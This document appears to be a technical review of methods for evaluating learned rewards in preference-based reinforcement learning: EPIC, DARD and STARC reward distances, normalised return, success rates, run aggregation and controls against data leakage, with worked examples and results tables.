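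| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | True, standard form | Shaped, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal weight on the four transitions, the correlation between the true and the shaped reward is 0.6, so the distance without standardisation is √0.2, or 0.447. Standardising the shaped reward uses its average over the next state, which is 1.5 for steps from state 0, −2.5 for steps from state 1 and −0.5 overall. For the step from 0 to 1, the standard form is 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The other steps are calculated in the same way. The two rewards have identical standard forms, so the EPIC distance is 0.

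EPIC also ignores any constant added to every sampled reward, which is right for tasks that never end. But in the corridor, adding 2 to the reward for every step made the agent stay inside forever. If the evaluator samples only steps taken before the exit, EPIC gives the original and the shifted reward a distance of 0. It detects the difference only if the sample includes steps in the final state, where both rewards are 0.

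### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the regret of an agent that is optimal for the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A$ be the expected return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\, K\, \lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards, and K describes how well the sample covers the behaviour of the two policies. At any time step, a transition may be at most K times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution.

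The formula guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to 0, but its limit on regret is loose at realistic distances. When the rewards have size 1 and γ is 0.99, all returns lie between −100 and 100. Even if K is 1, its smallest possible value, a distance of 0.05 only limits the regret to 80. At 0.125 the limit is 200, which the regret could never exceed anyway. K is usually much larger than 1. For a uniform sample over all transitions in a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the paper shows only that K is at most 40,000.

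An agent can do well even when the EPIC distance is large. For example, if the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is zero for any learned reward. Gleave and colleagues note that, for this reason, no distance between rewards can set a lower limit on regret in every environment.

The evidence for how well EPIC works in practice comes from its developers' own experiments. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave equivalent pairs of hand-written rewards a distance below 0.001. A more obvious method, correlating the returns of whole episodes, gave one such pair a distance of 0.56, because the episodes start in different places and shaping changes each return by an amount that depends on the start. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas training agents on the five rewards involved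 would have taken about four hours.

A harder test used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A simulated teacher supplied the preferences for one learned reward and the labels for another, a network trained by regression on the true reward values. Two more rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to get a misleading score on the measure. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

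| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
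| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Each of the three distance columns uses a different sample of transitions, collected by an agent acting at random, an expert, or a mixture that switches between the two. The returns come from new agents trained on each reward and scored on the true reward.

The distance separates the good from the bad among the four learned rewards whichever sample the evaluator uses, even when the maze's wall is moved. It is less useful for comparing the good ones. The preference-based reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, but it produced a better return in the changed maze than either of them, probably because of chance in training.

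The distance measured for Mirage depends heavily on the sample. The random agent and the expert both go near the remote spot too rarely, so the distance computed from either sample is close to 0, even though an agent trained on Mirage fails completely. Only the mixture both gets past the wall and strays from the direct route. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions. They point out that training an agent and watching it has the same weakness, because it also tests the reward only in the places the agent visits.

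The preference-based reward in this experiment also had far more data than is usual in PbRL. It was trained on 5 million time steps in five-step segments, while the 1,400 queries for the PEBBLE walker contained at most 140,000 time steps.

### Transitions that cannot happen

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, its averages include steps that no agent could take. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of a state and a next state, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. A teacher only sees clips of behaviour that occurred, so the reward network has no data on impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting across a room, and its output for them is arbitrary.

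Suppose now that an agent in state 1 of the two-state environment always has to return to state 0. A learned reward is exactly right for the three remaining transitions but gives 9 instead of 1 for the impossible step from state 1 to itself, so no agent can tell the difference. The averages still weight both states equally, so the wrong value raises the average for steps from state 1 from 0.5 to 4.5, which changes the standard form of every transition. Over the three possible transitions, the correlation between the standard forms falls to 0.82 and the distance rises to 0.30.

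Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls, a simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls. They wrote a reward that matched the true reward, up to shaping, on all feasible transitions and was random noise on the rest. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, but the agent trained on it earned a return of 12.2, compared with 9.6 for one trained on the true reward.

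Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

The formula is almost the same as in EPIC, but S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′ in one step. The averages for s and s′ therefore contain only feasible transitions. The correlation and the distance are computed as before. The model can be a simulator or a network trained to predict the next state.

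The most relevant result comes from Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Wulfe and colleagues trained one reward on preferences and another by regression on a shaped version of the true reward. Agents trained on the regression reward had an average return of 82.3, about as good as with the true reward, while those trained on the preference-based reward averaged 32.8. With transitions from random actions, EPIC gave the preference-based reward a smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the regression reward (0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the regression reward. It also did so with transitions from an expert, and with a learned model of the environment.

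The gap between those two DARD values is small for such a large difference in return. In Bouncing Balls, a preference-based reward had a DARD distance of 0.110, larger than either, yet agents trained on it beat those trained on the true reward. A DARD value alone therefore can't show whether a reward is good enough. At most, it can help rank rewards for the same task and sample of transitions. The Bouncing Balls test was also difficult for EPIC by design, because the input to the reward networks included a squared distance between s and s′, which becomes extreme when the agent teleports.

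EPIC includes impossible transitions because they may become possible if the environment changes, and its regret bound holds for any dynamics. DARD lacks this protection and relies on the environment staying roughly the same. It also compares each transition with its neighbours, so it does poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps. In those cases it measures mostly the noise in the learned reward.

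DARD can still include impossible transitions, because its last term combines a state reachable from s with one reachable from s′, and there may be no step between them. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that both measures perform worse when the sample contains only a small part of the possible transitions. Their measure, SRRD, adds more averages to the standard form to compensate. In their tests, rewards inferred from the same agent appeared more similar under SRRD than under the older measures, and rewards inferred from different agents appeared less similar.

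### STARC: matching the order of policies

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) want a distance of 0 to mean that two rewards put all policies in the same order. Such a distance has to ignore S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping and scale, so they can give the two equivalent versions of the gamble a distance above 0.

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and refers to a whole family of distances. The evaluator chooses a standard form c that removes shaping and S′-redistribution, a norm n that measures the size of the result, and a metric m:

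$$d(R_1, R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

Dividing by the size removes the scale. If a standardised reward is 0 everywhere, it stays as it is. One standard form, called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), uses the expected return V^π(s) from each state under a fixed policy π, which can be as simple as acting at random:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

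In the original two-state environment, a random policy earns an average of 0.5 per step under the true reward, so V^π is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 in both states. Shaping subtracts the potential from this value, which gives 1 in state 0 and −3 in state 1. The shaped reward for the step from 0 to 1 becomes 3 − 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5, as in EPIC, and the other steps also match. If an action had several possible outcomes, VAL would also average over them, which removes S′-redistribution.

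A policy can be represented as a vector that lists how often it makes each transition, with later steps discounted. Its return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. The vectors of two policies can differ only in certain directions, because any agent that enters a state also has to leave it. STARC removes the part of each reward that lies in directions where policies cannot differ and, up to constant factors, measures the angle between the remaining parts.

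Skalse and colleagues call a distance *sound* if a small value rules out a large loss. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the true and the learned reward. There must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

If true returns range from 0 to 100 and U times the distance is 0.1, then switching to a policy with an equal or higher return under the learned reward lowers the true return by at most 10. This bound covers agents that stop training early, whereas the bound in the original EPIC paper covers only optimal policies.

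A distance is *complete* if a large value implies that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that some pair of policies satisfies the same condition with a loss of at least L times the range times the distance. All STARC distances are both sound and complete, and any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Its regret bound depends on the size of individual rewards instead of the range of returns. Shaping with a huge potential makes the rewards huge without changing the gap between the best and the worst policy, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful. DARD is not complete either. In a three-state environment where the agent moves in a circle whatever it does, two rewards can be 0 for every possible step and differ only for impossible ones. All policies are then equally good under both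 rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is above 0.

These theorems don't give the sizes of U and L, and distances that are equivalent up to constant factors can still perform differently. Skalse and colleagues therefore generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and checked how well 223 measures correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. A different norm raised the figure for VAL to 0.873. For the standard form used in EPIC, one combination of norms lowered it from 0.778 to 0.052, so the choice of norm can matter more than the choice among the three methods.

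In large environments, the evaluator has to estimate V^π and the norms from samples, which adds noise. In Reacher, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, and the exact negative of the true reward had 1.71 instead of 2, the maximum for the norm used. A reward with a second, less valuable target had 1.26, and a random one had 1.38. The order is right, but the errors are so large that an evaluator couldn't tell from the value alone that a reward is perfect. All the rewards in these experiments were random or written by hand, so the experiments do not test STARC on rewards learned from preferences, where EPIC had problems.

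STARC is also useful in theoretical work, because its exact formula lets researchers calculate how large a learning method's error can be. Skalse and Abate use a version scaled to lie between 0 and 1 to study how rewards are inferred from a person's behaviour. They find that very mild errors in the assumed model of that behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### What the evaluator has to supply

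All these measures need the true reward, which limits them mostly to experiments with a known one. Beyond that, their requirements differ.

| Measure | What else it needs | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alignment | The same features in both rewards | Units of the features, sudden changes of plan |
| EPIC | Distributions of states, actions and transitions | Regions missing from the sample, impossible transitions |
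| DARD | The same, and a model of the environment | Errors in the model, neighbouring transitions with similar rewards |
| STARC with VAL | Samples from the environment, a fixed policy and its value for each reward | Choice of norm, errors in the estimated values |

Researchers disagree about STARC's extra requirement, an estimate of V^π. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing it is iterative and can take about as much computation as training a policy, which comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues reply, in effect, that the policy stays fixed, so the estimate is feasible wherever reinforcement learning is.

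When people answer the queries and there is no true reward to compare with, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a very large set of human answers. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. But an evaluator without the true reward cannot measure how far the stand-in is from it.

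Recent papers use EPIC, but the examples come from work bordering on PbRL. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) adapts it to rewards that are learned from demonstrations and depend only on images. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to rewards computed by vision-language models and also includes a PbRL baseline with a simulated teacher. Its sample has 2,000 observations, half from a random policy and half from one trained on the true reward, much like the mixture that exposed Mirage. It is still unclear how often papers that propose new PbRL methods report such a distance.

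*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distance measures for evaluating reward models without training a policy, and treats a lower EPIC distance as a sign of a better reward model. However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no overall correlation between EPIC distance and the agent's score. It examined four methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, and compared the best reward from each round with the benchmark's own. The rank correlation was −0.08 across ten robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 across a set of simulated locomotion and control tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The best rewards also did not get closer to the benchmark's reward over successive rounds.

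This does not contradict the regret bound, which guarantees nothing about rewards far from the reference. The sample was also small and narrow. It contained 1,024 transitions, with 128 further samples for the standard form, where Gleave and colleagues had used 32,768 of each. All the transitions came from competent policies, and an expert's transitions were the ones that had made Mirage look perfect.

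## Measuring the agent by return and success rate on the true reward

An evaluator who knows the true reward can also set the learned reward aside and score the agent's behaviour directly by its true return. Over N test episodes of T steps each, the true return of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

An agent's return is hard to interpret on its own. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, trained walkers that scored 980 on standing and 504 on running, out of a possible 1,000 per episode. The lower score could mean that the method learned running badly, or just that running is harder. Christiano and colleagues suggest a more useful standard, which is that the agent should ideally do nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

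### Dividing by a reference agent

B-Pref turns this standard into a number. Lee and colleagues train a reference agent on the true reward and divide:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-based agent}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the true reward}}$$

If the preference-based agent earns 760 and the reference earns 950, the normalised return is 760/950, or 0.80. Lee and colleagues compute it at convergence, when further training no longer changes the score much. They also give both agents the same exploratory pre-training so that neither gets a head start.

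The formula does not specify which algorithm trains the reference. If a weaker algorithm reached only 800 on the true reward, the same agent would have a normalised return of 0.95. Two papers can therefore report different values for equally good agents.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, use the same name for a different quantity. They compare the two agents throughout training and average the ratios:

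$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t^{\text{learned}}}{r_t^{\text{true}}}$$

Here T is the number of training steps, and the two terms in the fraction are the true rewards that the preference-based agent and the reference earn at training step t. Their study compares human labels with simulated ones on three walker tasks. The agents received 1,000 answers in ten sessions, the last at step 190,000. With simulated labels, the scores were:

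| Training steps | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 500,000 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The bottom row is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of steps. For walking, 0.38 × 0.54 + 0.62 × 0.91 is 0.77. An agent that learns slowly can therefore get a mediocre score even if it ends up almost as good as the reference. The average is useful if training time matters, but the score at the end of training is a better measure of how good the finished agent is.

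Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to the early steps, when both agents earn little. If the reference agent earns 100 in the first half of training and 900 in the second, and the preference-based agent earns 50 and 900, the ratios are 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.75, although the preference-based agent earned 95% as much overall.

An early ratio can also be high because neither agent has learned anything yet. In a separate test, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 steps after the first feedback session. The normalised return with simulated labels was 0.54 for standing, 0.69 for walking and 0.96 for running. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, so its ratio was probably high because the reference agent hadn't learned to run yet either.

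### Where the ratio fails

A ratio of returns makes sense only if zero means no achievement, and many rewards have no such zero. If a random agent has a return of −100, the reference −20 and the tested agent −40, the ratio is −40 / −20 = 2, which suggests that the tested agent is twice as good as the reference when it is worse.

The maze experiment of Gleave and colleagues has negative returns. The agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and the one trained on preferences scored −5.6, so dividing the second return by the first would give a ratio of 1.08. One of the failed agents would get a higher ratio, 5.25, despite its much lower return of −27.3.

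The problem also occurs when returns are positive. If a walker earns 450 and the reference earns 900, the ratio is 0.50. Adding 1 to the reward for each of the 1,000 steps doesn't change which policies are better, but it raises the ratio to 1,450 / 1,900, or 0.76.

The usual solution is to measure both agents from the level of a random one:

$$\frac{J(\text{tested}) - J(\text{random})}{J(\text{reference}) - J(\text{random})}$$

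In the first example this gives (−40 + 100) / (−20 + 100) = 60 / 80 = 0.75. Adding a constant to every return, or rescaling them all, leaves the score unchanged. But the score is reliable only if the reference is clearly better than random. If the random agent earns 10 and the reference 14, a measurement error of 2 in the tested agent's return moves its score by 0.5.

### The reference is not a ceiling

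The robots that Christiano and colleagues trained on 1,400 simulated answers performed slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, although Metcalf and colleagues describe such an agent as an upper bound on performance. With 700 answers, the robots nearly matched those agents on all eight tasks, but the robots' training was less stable and varied more between runs.

The results on seven Atari games were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never matched it but still improved a lot. The Breakout agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough answers.

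The choice of reference algorithm can change the result, as it does in the racing game Enduro. An agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the reference algorithm could learn little from the true reward, and simulated labels didn't help either. Human raters also gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the reference. But it scored only about as well as DQN, an older algorithm trained on the true reward, so it would have shown no advantage if DQN had been the reference.

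A score above 1 therefore means the learned reward was easier for that algorithm to learn from, or the reference was badly trained. The score is computed from the true reward, so it can't show that the agent found something better than the true reward.

The two agents may also differ in more than their reward. Yang and colleagues first train a general-purpose network on recorded behaviour without rewards, then adapt it to a task with 2,000 preference pairs. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, their agents averaged 826, compared with 562 for an older method that used the same kind of network and had access to true rewards. However, only their method retrained the network for each task. The same difference applied on the walker, where the older method scored slightly higher, with 720 against 699.

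Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, so evaluators don't have to choose a reference agent. They can compute that policy in a small grid world, but not for a simulated robot. For the walker, they know only that no return can exceed 1,000. A score of 980 on standing must therefore be close to the best possible, but 504 on running might be anything from poor to nearly perfect.

### When the end of an episode gives the task away

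A high true return is evidence about the teacher's answers only if the agent couldn't have earned it without them. This condition doesn't hold in tasks where the episode ends when the robot falls over.

A learned reward of 0.1 for every step contains no information from the teacher, but it can still raise the agent's true return if the true reward favors staying upright. When episodes end at a fall, a robot that falls after 50 steps collects 5, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 100, so the agent will learn to stay up. If the learned reward is −0.1 for every step, the agent will learn to fall over immediately. In both cases, the score depends on an arbitrary constant and the rule for ending episodes.

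This is why Christiano and colleagues stopped ending episodes when the robot fell and used a hidden penalty instead. When every episode has the same length, a constant reward gives the same total whatever the robot does, so the agent has to learn from comparisons that falling is bad.

Christiano and colleagues treated the Atari games similarly. Games still restarted after the player lost, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the simulated teacher counted a penalty at the point where the game would have ended. Besides the score, they hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Because of these changes, the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with those published for the standard tasks.

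Recorded data can leak the task too. An agent trained to stay close to recorded behaviour can do well even if its reward labels are wrong, an effect researchers call the *survival instinct*. Yang and colleagues mostly avoid D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour, for this reason. An evaluator can test for either kind of leak by training an agent on a constant reward and reporting its score alongside the others. Any true return this agent earns above the random level did not come from the teacher.

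### Success rate

The return is particularly hard to interpret when a task has a clear goal. A robot arm might collect a reasonable reward for hovering next to a button without ever pressing it. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, defines a success condition for each task and uses it for all evaluations, because reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is.

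The condition is a threshold on the state. Let $d_t$ be the distance between an object and its goal at step t, and let ε be the largest distance that counts as success. The evaluator can check the condition at any step or only at the last:

$$\text{any step: } \min_t d_t < \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{last step: } d_T < \varepsilon$$

The success rate is the share of test episodes that meet the condition. If ε is 5 cm and the arm pushes an object to within 3 cm of the goal but then knocks it 12 cm away, the episode is a success under the any-step rule and a failure under the last-step rule. The any-step rate is never lower than the last-step rate, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

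B-Pref includes two of these tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, and reports their success rates instead of the normalised return. The simulated teacher still compares segments by the reward function, so the success rate measures a condition that the teacher never used. If high reward does not reliably lead to success, an agent can learn exactly what the teacher preferred and still fail. A low success rate is therefore evidence against the learning method only if an agent trained on the true reward does better.

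Success rates leave out most of what happened in an episode. A robot that stops 6 cm from the goal gets the same score as one that never moves, and a robot that succeeds in 20 steps gets the same score as one that needs 200.

They are also noisy. If the chance of success is p, the standard error over n independent episodes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 0.8 over 50 episodes, the standard error is √(0.16 / 50), or about 0.06, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. If another agent succeeds in 0.7 of its 50 episodes, the difference of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.09 and could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

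### Giving credit for progress and speed

In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) argues that success rates discard so much information that benchmarks appear exhausted when they could still distinguish between systems. When two systems both succeed or both fail at a task, the comparison is a tie and gives no evidence about which is better. Across five groups of benchmarks, 74.9% of comparisons were ties.

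The proposed remedy applies the idea of PbRL to the evaluation: it compares pairs of trajectories. Scale the return so that 1 means success, and let g(R) be the first step at which a system reaches a return of R, or infinity if it never does. A measure called *return-paired preference* goes through all the levels of return that either system reached and checks which system got there first:

$$\Delta(A, B) = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1}) \, \text{sgn}\big[g_B(R_k) - g_A(R_k)\big]$$

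The sign is +1 if A was first, −1 if B was first and 0 for a tie. For instance, suppose the first part of a task is worth 0.6 and the second 0.4. System A finishes the first part at step 10 and the second at step 40, while B finishes them at steps 20 and 30. Both succeed, so their success rates are equal. Return-paired preference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, in favour of A.

An alternative, *lexicographic return*, compares the two systems only at the highest level that they reached at different times. Here that level is the full return, and B reached it first, so B ranks higher. The choice between the two measures depends on how much early progress is worth, which can't be determined from the data.

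Diaz compared these measures on 12 to 54 systems per benchmark. A further test used agents in three simple reinforcement learning environments. Each agent was an optimal policy with a different amount of added noise, so their true order was known.

| Measure | Tied comparisons | Pairs of systems with a significant difference | Known order recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.9% | 58.5% | 12.8% |
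| Partial return | 49.7% | 73.4% | 12.8% |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9% | 77.8% | 95.6% |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% |

Partial return is the highest return a system reached, regardless of time. It accounts for most of the increase in significant differences, so giving credit for unfinished tasks alone helps a lot. None of the measures showed a significant difference between two sets of runs from the same system, which suggests the extra differences are real.

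The results in the last column are less surprising given that the noisy agents usually reached the goal in the end and differed mainly in how they got there, which favors any measure that counts time. A much simpler score, success divided by the number of steps, recovered 91.8% of the order.

Most of the benchmarks are text-based or software tasks, and none of the experiments involve PbRL. The method also assumes that the return never falls during an episode, which rules out tasks with a penalty per step, such as the corridor. Diaz acknowledges that the measures are less valid when intermediate returns don't reflect real progress, which is the reason *Meta-World* gives for using success.

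### From several runs to one number

Two training runs of the same method can produce very different agents, because the initial network weights and the agent's exploration are random. More test episodes don't reduce this variation. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the evaluator tests the agents from five runs on 50 episodes each. The standard error of the average is about 0.05. Unlimited test episodes would only reduce it to about 0.045, while 20 runs of 50 episodes would reduce it to less than 0.03.

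Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each simulated-label curve on the robotics tasks and three on Atari, but had only one run for each human-feedback curve. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues use ten runs and report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For eight runs with normalised returns of 0.20, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, the ordinary mean is 0.83 and the interquartile mean, from the middle four, is 0.91.

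The interquartile mean describes a typical run better and varies less across repeats of the whole experiment. But it leaves out the failed run, and someone who can train only one agent would want to know that one in eight failed. Lee and colleagues therefore also give the mean and the median in their appendix.

They add 95% confidence intervals from a *bootstrap*. They draw ten scores at random from the ten runs, allowing repeats, and compute the interquartile mean. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

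Many papers report a standard deviation instead, which readers can easily mistake for the uncertainty of the average. Yang and colleagues give success rates of 71.2 ± 9.5% for their method and 70.0 ± 8.8% for a competitor on a button-pressing task with human labels. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs, so the standard errors are about 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points. The difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of nearly 6, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

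Averages over tasks can hide failures as well. In the same paper, a point has to reach one of four corners. The method's average score is 571, but its scores for the individual corners are 927, 598, 753 and 6. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on the last corner mainly to recorded data that rarely covers it.

The evaluator must also choose which version of the agent to score. Training on a learned reward can be unstable, so the last checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one. Reporting the best checkpoint's score instead inflates the result. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.8 and the evaluator tests each on 50 episodes, the best of the ten will score about 0.89 on average. Retesting the selected checkpoint on fresh episodes would remove this bias.

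A more basic objection is that picking the best checkpoint requires the true reward, which a person training an agent from real preferences doesn't have. The same applies to tuning. Lee and colleagues tune every algorithm separately for each environment. If they did so by true return, as is usual, their scores show what a method can achieve with information it would not have in practice.

### When the benchmark changes

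Scores are also comparable only if they come from the same version of the task. Meta-World's developers rewrote many of its rewards after users reported problems with them. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) notes that, as a result, its results for existing methods differ from those in the original benchmark paper.

*Meta-World+* (2025) found that the mixture of versions had led researchers to wrong conclusions about which algorithms were better. Methods that learn many tasks at once were very sensitive to the scale of the rewards. The new release keeps both old sets of reward functions, rather than adding a third, and lets the user select either.

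These experiments did not test PbRL, but changing the reward probably matters even more in PbRL, because it changes the simulated teacher as well as the score. A new formula can reverse which of two segments the teacher prefers. Even if the formula only doubles every reward, a teacher whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model will make fewer mistakes. The agent can therefore get different information about the task even when the success condition stays the same.

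### What papers report now

B-Pref proposed a common way to report results, but the two papers from 2026 do not follow it.

| Work | Score | Runs | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | True return | 5 on robots, 3 on Atari | Mean |
| Lee and colleagues | Normalised return, success rate | 10 | Interquartile mean, 95% interval |
| Metcalf and colleagues | True return, ratio averaged over training | 10 | Mean, standard error |
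| Kharyal and colleagues | True return | 5 | Every run, mean, significance tests |
| Yang and colleagues | True return, success rate | 5 | Mean, standard deviation |

Kharyal and colleagues plot the agent trained on the true reward next to the other agents instead of dividing their scores by its score. Readers can see all five runs, including any that failed, and judge how strong the reference is. The paper also reports how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories, so the agent's score isn't its only evidence about the learned reward.

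Kharyal and colleagues also test whether the differences are statistically significant. They compare their new method, which learns from ratings, with four others in each of six environments. Since making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by accident, they divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and require a p-value below 0.0125. By this standard, their method learned faster than all the others in three environments and reached higher final returns in four.

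The correction covers only the four comparisons within one environment. Across six environments and two outcomes, speed and final return, there are 48 comparisons, and dividing the significance level by 48 would lower the threshold to about 0.001. With five runs per method, only large and consistent differences would meet that threshold.

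## Why a good score does not prove a good reward, and the reverse

Papers on PbRL usually report how well the trained agent scores on the true reward, and readers can easily take a high score as proof that the method recovered that reward. This inference rests on three assumptions:

- The agent could not have scored as well without the learned reward.
- The finished reward function is enough to teach the behaviour, without the earlier versions that the agent also trained on.
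- Only a reward function equivalent to the true one leads to such behaviour.

The last assumption fails because two reward functions can share an optimal policy and still rank the other policies differently. An agent that follows the shared policy gets a perfect score, so its score can't show that the two functions differ.

An agent can even do well without a separate reward function. Yang, Hsu and colleagues adjust their pre-trained network directly to the teacher's choices. On the walker, this approach gave an average return of 795, compared with 601 for a version that first fitted a Bradley-Terry reward.

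### Scores that come from the data

In *offline* PbRL, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without acting in the environment. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common offline algorithm, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated value. If every reward is zero, every action has the same value, so the algorithm imitates them all equally, and the agent will look competent if a competent robot produced the recordings.

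In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that trivial reward functions produced good policies on many offline benchmarks. They concluded that these benchmarks are unsuitable for evaluating learned rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) got good policies on many datasets even when they trained on the negative of the true reward.

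Imitation alone doesn't explain that result. Li and colleagues attribute it to the pessimism of offline algorithms, which give low value estimates to actions that the data do not cover. If the recordings of a hopping robot stop whenever it falls, for example, the agent has to stay upright to remain in covered states for a long time, whatever the labels are.

A constant-reward control, with every reward set to zero, shows how much of the score comes from the data alone. Random rewards show the effect of adding noise, and negated true rewards show whether the labels matter.

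*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three controls on seven Meta-World tasks. Its method learns from only ten answers per task. The table compares the method's normalised returns with those of the controls and the best of four older methods, which also received ten answers.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | Best older method | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
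| Coffee push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
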